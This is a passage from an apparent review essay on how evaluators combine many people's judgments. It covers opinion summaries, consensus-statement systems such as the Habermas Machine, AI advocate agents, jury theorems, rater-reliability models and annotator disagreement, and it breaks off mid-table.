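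Reference summaries can have the same fault. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* describes earlier work in which both LLM-written summaries and the reference summaries underrepresented perspectives in the source material. If an evaluation uses a reference that leaves out the 20 people who said yes, a model that mentions them gets no credit for it and may lose marks for adding something that isn't in the reference.

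Better prompts can help somewhat. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, put the summarising task in terms of frequencies, because people reason with less bias about counts than about abstract proportions. This made summaries fairer, especially with larger models. Smaller models may struggle to extract the frequencies, according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*.

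Another option is to publish a selection of real answers. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) develops selection methods based on a guarantee called justified representation. With 100 people and five places, if any 20 people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of something in the selection. The guarantee would cover the 20 people who said yes if they all approved of one statement. Publishing real answers also avoids distortion through rewriting, though readers still have to work out how common each opinion is.

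### Statements written to win approval

Some systems aim instead to write a statement that the whole group will endorse. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one built at DeepMind. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements, a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average.

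Groups preferred these statements to ones from ordinary prompted models more than 70% of the time. Participants also rated the system's best statement above the best opinion from another group member in 65% of comparisons, although those members hadn't been trying to write a consensus. On questions that divided the group, at least one statement had unanimous support 40.8% of the time. Choosing drafts to please the least satisfied member made no measurable difference, perhaps because the drafts were too similar.

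The system sometimes wrote a statement without using one or two people's opinions, and did not tell them. Those people agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but did not rate the statements' quality significantly lower. So the statements depended on what people had written, and a quality rating would not have shown that someone had been left out.

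The Habermas Machine extends this approach. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The system drafts statements from the members' opinions, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule whose result isn't affected by adding near-identical drafts. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions.

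Seventy-five groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but weren't professionals. Participants preferred the revised statements to the initial ones in about two-thirds of cases. After the discussions, the gap between the larger and smaller camps in a group had grown by about eight percentage points on average. The gap didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

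Tessler and colleagues also measured the influence of minorities. They turned each text into numbers, placed it on a line from "agree" to "disagree", and modelled each group statement as a weighted average of the majority's and minority's positions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their positions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is good evidence that the system didn't simply side with the majority. But a position between two others may be one that nobody holds, like the mean of 0.75 in the message question, and the method doesn't show whether the statements included the minority's reasons.

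### Why an acceptable statement may be a poor summary

A consensus statement succeeds if people are willing to endorse it, even if it doesn't accurately summarise what they said. In a randomly chosen example from Bakker and colleagues, three people were asked about lowering speed limits. One said yes, one wanted to reduce some limits in built-up areas, and one thought the limits were mainly fine. The system's statement began "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate" and used the first person's points about pollution and fuel as reasons for educating drivers. This may be a reasonable compromise, but it is inaccurate as a summary because two of the three wanted at least some limits lowered.

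The 155 outside raters in the Habermas Machine study rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators', and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions and included the minority view. The groups' preference for the machine's statements therefore doesn't show that those statements were fairer summaries.

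People can also endorse a statement because it is vague. All 100 people might accept "parents should balance a child's privacy and safety", which leaves open whether this parent may read the messages. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that optimising for endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements. It also notes that the reward model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, in which case a fair voting rule would combine inaccurate votes.

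The process also changes people's opinions. In the Habermas Machine study, participants said in 30.1% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's, and overall they shifted towards the majority. A final statement may therefore describe people's views after the discussion better than their views before it. That would make it the wrong reference for an evaluator who wants to know what the public thinks without such a discussion.

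Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree. That may happen, but high approval doesn't show that it did. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which tests AI-written statements for political parties, similarly points out that a statement in which each faction recognises its own view can still hide the disagreement between them, which voters may need to see to choose a party.

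In a 2025 letter, the subject of MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it more objective than it was. Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the system gives humans a secondary role. Volpe questions in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

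Changing the voting rule could address part of the problem. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes guaranteeing that minority groups can block the statements they most oppose. That would make it harder to present a majority's position as common ground, but a statement that nobody blocks can still be vague.

### Giving each person an advocate

A developer can give each person an AI agent that argues for them, instead of asking one model to read everyone's opinions and write a text. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, call these "pluralistic agents". They first had agents for simulated people write AI policies in prose. In 1,000 discussions, the agents always agreed at the earliest opportunity, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the result. The researchers therefore switched to having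 the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another. The switch suggests that prose let the agents agree without settling much.

In the main experiment, 746 people each tried three ways of setting such a budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, the baseline, a single model interviewed them, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone. The baseline is closest to an ordinary summary, although only one of its five interviews was with a real person.

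On average, participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with the agents at 6.9 and with the single model at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. For the direct comparison of all three, the published effect sizes imply that the agents closed about 58% of the satisfaction gap.

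People liked having an advocate more than handing their views to a single model. However, the experiment doesn't show that the advocates produced more representative budgets. Anthis and colleagues note that their simple task made changes in the group's decisions hard to detect. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the satisfaction gap between agents and direct discussion.

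Advocates also bring a new kind of unfairness, because a person's influence could depend on how well they instruct their agent or which model it uses. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents got budgets closer to their person's wishes when that person told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also did better, and results varied by model, with Claude Opus 5 the most influential of the five tested. In the study with real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

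Agents may also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of agents with 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken. All members gave the same final answer in 51% of the human groups, 85% of the groups of ordinary chat agents and 96% of the groups of reasoning agents. The task had a correct answer, so the gap might differ for questions of value.

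*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used AI agents to recreate a South Korean citizens' panel that had recommended resuming construction of two nuclear reactors. With all six models tested, the simulated citizens favoured halting construction after deliberating. Yet all six models answered correctly when asked directly what the real panel had recommended.

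## When is a combined answer more trustworthy than one person's, and how can that be tested?

Evaluators lose information whenever they combine answers, whether by vote or written summary. The best argument for combining them anyway is that some of the lost information is error. If five people count the sheep in a photograph, one may skip a sheep and another may count one twice, but the most common count will probably be right. This argument is weaker for the message question, because the 20 people who said yes haven't obviously made a mistake.

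### Why a majority can beat its members

Condorcet published a mathematical version of the argument in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that everyone has the same chance of being right, above one-half, and that each person is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

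With five people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

| People voting | Majority right if each person is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each person is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows what happens when most people have the wrong idea. Asking more of them makes the combined answer worse.

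Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people can vote in secret and still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Survey respondents all read the same question, so one misleading phrase can affect all of them.

Suppose people answer a test independently, and three-quarters of the questions are straightforward while the rest are misleading. Each person has a 70% chance of getting a straightforward question right, but only a 30% chance on a misleading one, so the average person is right 60% of the time. If the chance were 60% on every question, a majority of five would be right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 would be right 98% of the time. On this test, the figures are 67% and 75%. The larger group gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong, and adding more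 people doesn't correct those errors.

When people differ in ability, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best person's answer. If one person is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The evaluator would do better to ask the first person alone, or to give that person's vote more weight.

The theorem also needs some fact, independent of the vote, that makes one answer correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that fact could be a standard a society has constructed, provided the standard existed before the vote. An ambiguous question is often the bigger obstacle. "Should this parent read the messages?" could be about what would best protect the child or what most parents would accept, and someone may be good at judging one and bad at judging the other.

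### Five respondents as a sample

The same calculation applies to sampling, where the "correct" answer is the one most of the population would give. Suppose a population splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. If an evaluator picks five people at random, each has a 60% chance of holding the majority view, so the panel's majority matches the population's 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the evaluator bases the reference answer on the minority view.

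For this purpose, the theorem's assumptions are easy to meet. Random selection from a large population makes the answers independent, and the chance of picking someone from the majority is above one-half by definition. Larger random panels therefore always help, but how much they help depends on the split. To reduce the risk of a wrong majority to 5%, an evaluator needs about 65 respondents for a 60–40 split and about 6,800 for a 51–49 split. A larger sample of volunteers can make the result worse. If only 40% of a forum's users share the population's majority view, surveying more of them makes a wrong majority more likely.

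A small panel can also hide disagreement altogether. If 80% of people would give the same label, five random raters will be unanimous about one-third of the time.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

When raters differ in ability, an evaluator can try to estimate each rater's reliability and weight their votes accordingly. On a yes-or-no question, for example, one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five dissenters who are each right 60% of the time, if their errors are independent. The first rater's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of their answer, while the five dissenting votes together give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, in favor of the other.

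Measuring reliability seems to require the correct answers, which the evaluator doesn't have. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate both at once. To see how their model works, suppose ten people label 100 comments as "toxic" or "fine". They all agree that 40 are toxic and 40 are fine. The other 20 are sarcastic. Seven raters consider these fine, while three with a stricter standard consider them toxic. The model proceeds as follows:

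1. It takes the vote shares as provisional probabilities. Each sarcastic comment starts with a 30% probability of being toxic.
2. It estimates each rater's pattern of errors from these probabilities. The seven appear to miss 13% of toxic comments but never to flag a fine one. The three appear to catch every toxic comment but to flag 26% of the fine ones.
3. It recalculates the probabilities, using each rater's error pattern to decide how much their vote should count. Each sarcastic comment's probability of being toxic falls to about 0.003%.
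4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. At the end, the three raters appear to flag one-third of all fine comments by mistake.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For each possible label, the model multiplies how common the label is by the chance that each rater would have voted as they did if that label were true. For a sarcastic comment, this gives 0.46 × 0.13⁷ for "toxic" and 0.54 × 0.26³ for "fine", and the second is about 30,000 times larger. The model therefore gives a probability of almost 1 to labels that 30% of the raters voted against.

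The three raters score badly because the model allows only one true label per comment, so it counts any consistent departure from that label as error. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. Three people who each flagged 20 of the 60 fine comments by accident would almost never flag the same 20. These three did, which is strong evidence that they share a standard, but the model can't represent a second standard. An evaluator can look for one by checking whether the outvoted raters agree with each other.

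*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Exact agreement was 0.39, compared with 0.62 among the experienced annotators in the previous round. A Dawid–Skene model would probably treat the newcomer's extra labels as false positives. That may be correct, since new annotators do misread guidelines. But the newcomer may also have noticed stigma that the other two had learned to overlook, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

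Measuring reliability by agreement causes the same difficulty with panels of LLMs. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) combined the answers of 11 models by plain majority vote to label texts without human help. It cites earlier studies in which voting beat Dawid–Skene and similar models for panels of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. Compared with human labels, the majority's labels scored 0.987 out of 1 for sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 types, but they were less reliable for judging why one scientific paper cites another. The researchers also scored each model's skill by how often it agreed with the majority, so a model's score falls when it is right and most of the others share a mistake.

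### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists who study an unfamiliar culture don't know which answers to their questions are right according to that culture, or which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed cultural consensus theory to estimate both. The theory also includes a test of whether the informants share a single answer key.

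The theory assumes that everyone answers from the same key, that they answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Each respondent knows some share of the key and guesses the rest at random. If a question has L options, two respondents who know shares d₁ and d₂ give the same answer with probability

d₁d₂ + (1 − d₁d₂)/L.

The first term is the chance that both people know the answer. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer with probability 1/L. If their shares are 0.8 and 0.7 and there are two options, they both know the answer 56% of the time. They match by luck in half of the remaining 44% of cases, so they match 78% of the time.

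A researcher can run this calculation backwards without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose a third respondent matches the first on 70% of questions and the second on 67.5%. Removing the lucky matches gives d₁d₂ = 0.56, d₁d₃ = 0.40 and d₂d₃ = 0.35. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64, so the first respondent knows 0.8 of the key. With more than three respondents, there are more equations than unknowns, so the researcher looks for the best overall fit. The researcher then estimates the key itself, giving more weight to the respondents who know more of it.

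Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Their estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the real answers. The answer key they recovered was right on 39 questions. The exception was a statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was Burton, which most of the students wrongly believed. With only four students, two of them weak, the method still got 37 questions right. If the assumptions hold and respondents know 70% of the answer key on average, nine people are enough to settle 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence.

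The test for a single key uses the match rates. If there is only one, the corrected match rate for each pair is the product of the two people's knowledge levels, so one pattern explains the whole table of match rates. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such patterns, called factors, gives each one an eigenvalue that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The first eigenvalue should usually be at least three times the second. Everyone should also have a positive score on the first factor.

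Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews from a Guatemalan town, where people had classified 27 diseases as contagious or not and as needing hot or cold remedies. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, so the informants seemed to share an answer key. For remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. The researchers concluded that these people had no common set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although a majority vote would still have labeled every disease "hot" or "cold".

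However, the three-to-one rule can easily miss a small subculture. If 90 respondents share one key, 10 share an unrelated one, and everyone knows the same proportion of their own group's key, then the two eigenvalues have the same ratio as the group sizes, 9 to 1, apart from sampling noise. The data therefore pass, and the 10 appear to know nothing. Under the same conditions, the rule would miss any minority smaller than a quarter of the sample.

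Larger groups can also go undetected if their answer keys overlap. Suppose a sample of 100 people splits 60 to 40, and the two keys agree on 80% of the yes-or-no questions. The ratio is then about 4.3 to 1, and everybody has a positive score. On the remaining 20% of questions, the combined key matches the answers of the 60 people and counts those of the other 40 as wrong.

The rule can also reject good data. In *Consensus Analysis*, the notes to their software, Jamieson-Lane and Purzycki report that simulated data meeting all the method's assumptions rarely reached the three-to-one ratio. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose checking how well a single answer key and the estimates of people's knowledge predict the answers they gave. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) adds a test of whether some respondents know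 more than others or were just lucky.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that none of this works on one question at a time. The evaluator can't tell from the 100 answers to the message question whether the respondents share an answer key, and would need their answers to a set of questions about parents and privacy.

### Several keys, and panels of language models

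Researchers can also allow for more than one key from the start. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, argue that there can be several "ground truths" when groups hold incompatible views. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) used a model that estimates the number of keys from the data. They applied it to a survey in which 2,105 US adults had answered 62 questions about AI. The model found four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The smallest group was consistently the most positive and the group of 218 the most negative. A model with a single key would have mostly described the largest group and scored the others as less knowledgeable.

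Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the original theory to compare people with language models. They took answers to the World Values Survey from ten countries and asked ten LLMs to answer as someone from each country would, using six prompts. They then estimated one key from the people and another from the models. The models agreed with each other more than the people did, both on corruption and on science and technology. The two keys matched on at least 80% of the corruption questions but on fewer than half of the science and technology questions, where an evaluator who took the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been badly wrong.

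Their result for happiness and well-being is harder to interpret. In the five less ethnically diverse countries, the models agreed with each other much less than the people did, which Pothugunta and Lalor describe as a failure to form a coherent consensus. But that part of the survey asks, for instance, how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food. Two honest people can give different answers without either knowing more than the other. If most people in a country give the same answer, it is because they live in similar circumstances, so the theory's assumption of a shared key doesn't really fit.

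### How much disagreement is error?

Asking people the same question twice can reveal error in their answers. Suppose respondents repeat their own yes-or-no answer 82% of the time, but two different respondents agree only 60% of the time. One explanation is that everybody has a settled view and misreports it 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In that case, two people with the same view would also agree 82% of the time, so about one-third of pairs would have to hold opposite views to bring the overall rate down to 60%. The method is rough because people may remember their first answer or change their minds.

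In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective 250 texts were, then rated them again later. Each annotator's second ratings correlated only moderately with their first. The two sets of second ratings were closer to each other (a correlation of 0.678) than to either annotator's earlier ratings, so much of the original disagreement can't have come from settled differences of opinion. But the researchers had chosen the texts partly by how far apart the first ratings were, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme the second time, so the results may exaggerate how inconsistent the annotators would be on ordinary texts.

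Asking people the same question twice can also help distinguish careless dissenters from people with a different view. Romney and colleagues describe a study by the anthropologist Boster, who asked Aguaruna people in Peru to name varieties of manioc growing in their gardens. The people who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves when he asked again, which suggests that those who disagreed mostly knew less about manioc. The three strict raters of sarcastic comments would instead repeat their own labels while disagreeing with the majority.

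A consistent answer can still be wrong. Someone who thinks Burton starred in *Spartacus* will probably say so both times. Researchers can learn more by asking people to explain their answers. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) did this for a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between people, not from each person being unsure.

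The same study included 12 items meant as quality checks, on which earlier annotators had been unanimous. The new annotators disagreed about these too, so using them as a filter could have removed sincere answers.

The explanations also show how two different answers can both be reasonable. According to *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people often gave different labels because they were judging different claims in the same text. In about 13% of the dataset, they gave the same label but had understood the text differently, so agreement can also hide differences. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators also judged the explanations, including their own, and a label counted as an error if the person who gave it no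 longer accepted the reason for it.

Some disagreements come from badly defined categories. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and agreed on 51.1% of them. The three most common confusions accounted for 244 of the 489 disagreements, and all three involved the residual category, for posts that didn't belong in any of the others. On the 513 posts that both annotators put in one of the main categories, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.514, compared with 0.378 overall. Better instructions for the residual category would probably help, but the annotators still disagreed often on posts that neither found hard to place.

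These studies don't yield a general noise rate, and there probably isn't one, because the causes of noise vary so much between tasks. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation. It lists five sources of problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look the same in a table of labels but need different remedies. More training might reduce careless errors, but it can't supply information that is missing from a text. If the raters have different values, training might raise agreement only by teaching them all to apply the researchers' standard.

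### Which questions meet the assumptions?

Kraus and Kroll divide labelling tasks into three types. In the first, people report things that anyone can observe, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document. In the second, they recognise a pattern that guidelines can define fairly well, such as what an image shows, though some images are ambiguous. In the third, their answers depend on their own beliefs and experiences, such as whether a remark is sexist. The case for a combined answer generally weakens from the first type to the third, but common misconceptions can also undermine it on matters of fact.

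| Question | Likely problem with the assumptions | What more respondents add |
|---|---|---|
| How often does "Susan" appear in this document? | Few, if people count carefully | Fewer mistakes |
| Who starred in *Spartacus*? | Most people may share a false belief | More confidence in a wrong answer |
| What does this blurred photograph show? | Everyone has the same poor evidence | Some help with careless mistakes, but no clearer evidence |
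| Which diseases do people here consider contagious? | There may be more than one local answer key | A better estimate of local belief, though not of medical fact |
| Is this remark sexist? | People apply different standards | A better estimate of how many people hold each view |

The message question belongs with the last of these. Some of the 100 people may have misread it, and asking them again would help show how many. But most of the differences between "never", "only if there are signs of danger" and "yes" probably come from how people weigh a teenager's privacy against safety. With 10,000 randomly chosen people instead of 100, the evaluator could estimate much more precisely what share say "never", but that wouldn't make "never" more likely to be the right advice.

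## What is lost when disagreement is collapsed?

If most of the 100 people answered the message question sincerely, an evaluator who records only "never" discards real differences of opinion along with the noise. The evaluator could easily keep some of this information, such as the 45/35/20 split. Most datasets lack other details, such as how sure people were or what other answers they would have accepted, because nobody asked for them.

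### The shares behind the winner

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement between annotators carries information, though researchers had long treated it as a fault in the data. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms, and let each worker mark several. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split over a sentence that only hinted that antibiotics treat the disease, by describing the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce. The votes showed how clearly each sentence expressed the relation, and reducing them to a single label per sentence would have lost that information.

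Aroyo and Welty also warned that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that locations never change, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington even though the sentence was about her getting away from it. The article goes too far, though, when it claims that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. A sentence can be unclear about whether antibiotics treat typhus even though the medical fact is settled.

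If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each item should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using about 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, fifty people used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. The researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the ratings they had held back. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster. For example, raters divided over whether swatting something always means hitting it forcefully. Most pairs had only one cluster, so a single value summarized them fairly.

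Giving raters more context didn't reduce disagreement. In a separate test, ratings varied more when people read a whole paragraph than when they read one sentence or one word. Longer texts may have made people less careful, but we wouldn't expect carelessness alone to produce separate clusters.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Two of these items show that a 3–2 vote can reflect either real division or a majority that a larger panel would overturn. In one, annotators read that a person is gliding with a huge parachute and judged whether it follows that the person is "falling to safety". Three of the five original annotators had said yes, and the 100 new ones split 50–50 between "yes" and "can't tell". In the other, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones.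 Three of the five original annotators had said it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "can't tell".

In two of the paper's three sets, exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed on each item. The majority label changed on 25% of the items in one of these sets and 32% in the other. Nie and colleagues picked these items for their low agreement, so the rates for a whole dataset would be lower.

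Raters can remain divided even when only one answer is valid. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a language task on which raters disagreed although only one label was typically correct. They disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario. In such cases, the share of raters who chose each answer is still worth keeping as a measure of how difficult the question is.

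People can disagree even about common sense. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, with about 23 raters per statement. Raters said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and everyone expected most others to agree. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 of 21 agreed. An answer key based on majority votes would mark both statements "yes". The question about other people also adds information that the percentage who agreed leaves out, because a person can reject a claim while knowing that most people accept it.

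Published answer keys often differ from what people say. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people a sample of 270 questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, humour and morality. On average, people's answers matched the single official answer 69.7% of the time. They matched it 88% of the time on simple ethical questions but only 45% of the time on judging whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would get 50%.

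The overall average could reflect either of two different problems. If 70% of people agreed with every official answer, each answer would be the majority view but would hide the minority's disagreement. If everyone agreed with 70% of the answers and rejected the rest, the rejected answers would misreport human opinion. The 45% result suggests that at least some of the official answers about supportive remarks have the second problem, because average agreement can't fall below 50% when every answer is the majority choice between two options.

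### Who holds which view

An evaluator who keeps only the share of people giving each answer still can't see which groups gave it. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the country's privileges for Bumiputera, a category covering Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% wanted to keep the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment across race and religion. But 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep them, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Someone who saw only the national figures might think that young Malaysians everywhere were evenly divided.

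Losing track of who gave which answer can also make an answer key look arbitrary. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that different panels usually label different items. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, and each goes to a different panel. Most of one panel finds the insult hateful and most of the other doesn't, so the posts get opposite labels. The labels look inconsistent unless a researcher knows which annotator gave which label and can see that the panels had different standards.

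People with relevant experience may be too few to win a vote. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe earlier research in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labeled gang-related tweets differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on ordinary crowdsourcing platforms, so a majority vote there would usually go against them.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, argues that disagreement is collapsed throughout the field. It blames majority voting and the usual agreement statistics, because researchers can improve those statistics by removing annotators who dissent. In one study it discusses, developers could choose the make-up of a simulated jury, and changing it altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. That is a lot of decisions for a large website,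 though the other 86% stayed the same.

The review finds that views can also disappear before anyone votes. Workers who fear losing their pay may give the answer they think the client wants. Workers who check labels suggested by a model tend to accept them. Another study in the review found that 42% of experiments dropped categories with few people in them while preparing the data, which left out minorities. Munir and colleagues sort the literature by theme. Their review is good evidence that these problems occur in many kinds of annotation, but it doesn't estimate how often they change a final label.

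Recording age, gender and ethnicity would restore some of this information. Munir and colleagues doubt it would be enough, because two people in the same category can have very different experience of the subject.

### How strongly, and for what reasons

Ying and colleagues asked participants to rate each answer on a slider from 0 to 100, then rate their confidence in that judgment, whereas most benchmarks ask for a single choice. One question was whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The official answer is "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark's supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. Across the benchmarks, people often gave middling ratings with high confidence. They thought the truth lay between the two answers, so a two-option question would have forced them to exaggerate.

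People can also disagree while each is confident. In 2015 a photograph of a dress became famous because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold, and nearly everyone was sure. If an evaluator had recorded only each person's choice, the shares would look the same as if everyone had been guessing. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in some questions about irony, where answers clustered at both ends of the scale and people were confident in them. Similarly, the 45 people who answered "never" to the message question could include some who would be outraged by secret reading and others who barely decided against it.

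People's reasons can help show what a disagreement is about. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social-media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The workers disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive". On the other 545, at least one worker chose "normal", so the boundary between hateful and offensive accounts for a large part of the disagreement but less than half.

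Muhumuza and colleagues think people disagree at this boundary because they have different thresholds for hate. The words that workers highlighted support this explanation. For each pair of workers, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, probably because they noticed the same insult but judged its severity differently. However, three workers per post are too few to rule out that a particular dissenter misread the post.

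Highlighting shows what people reacted to but not why they judged it as they did. Researchers need written explanations or a discussion to learn the reasons. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and that discussion among local experts can reveal context that a label omits.

### Which answers go together

Suppose an evaluator also asks the 100 people whether a parent should secretly track a teenager's phone, and reduces both questions to yes or no. On each question, 60 people say no. If they are the same 60 people, an answer key of "no" and "no" describes most of the group. But the totals would be the same if only 20 people said no to both, while 40 objected only to the reading and another 40 only to the tracking.

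An answer key that combines many people's answers to three questions may not match any one person's full set of answers. This happens in List and Pettit's workplace example, where each employee rejected a different premise. To check for it, the evaluator has to know which answers came from the same person.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used this information to train a classifier in which one shared part processes the text and a separate output predicts each annotator's label. They tested it on hate speech, with 18 annotators, and on six emotions, with 82. On all seven tasks, a majority vote of its predicted labels did at least as well as a classifier trained on majority labels. The spread of its predictions was also a better guide to where people would disagree than standard measures of a model's uncertainty.

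Muhumuza and colleagues tried the same approach on HateXplain and got a less encouraging result. They compared it with training on each post's majority label and with training on the proportion of each label a post received. They counted a prediction as accurate if it matched the majority label.

| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy where workers agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Gap, in points |
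|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 |
| Shares of labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 |
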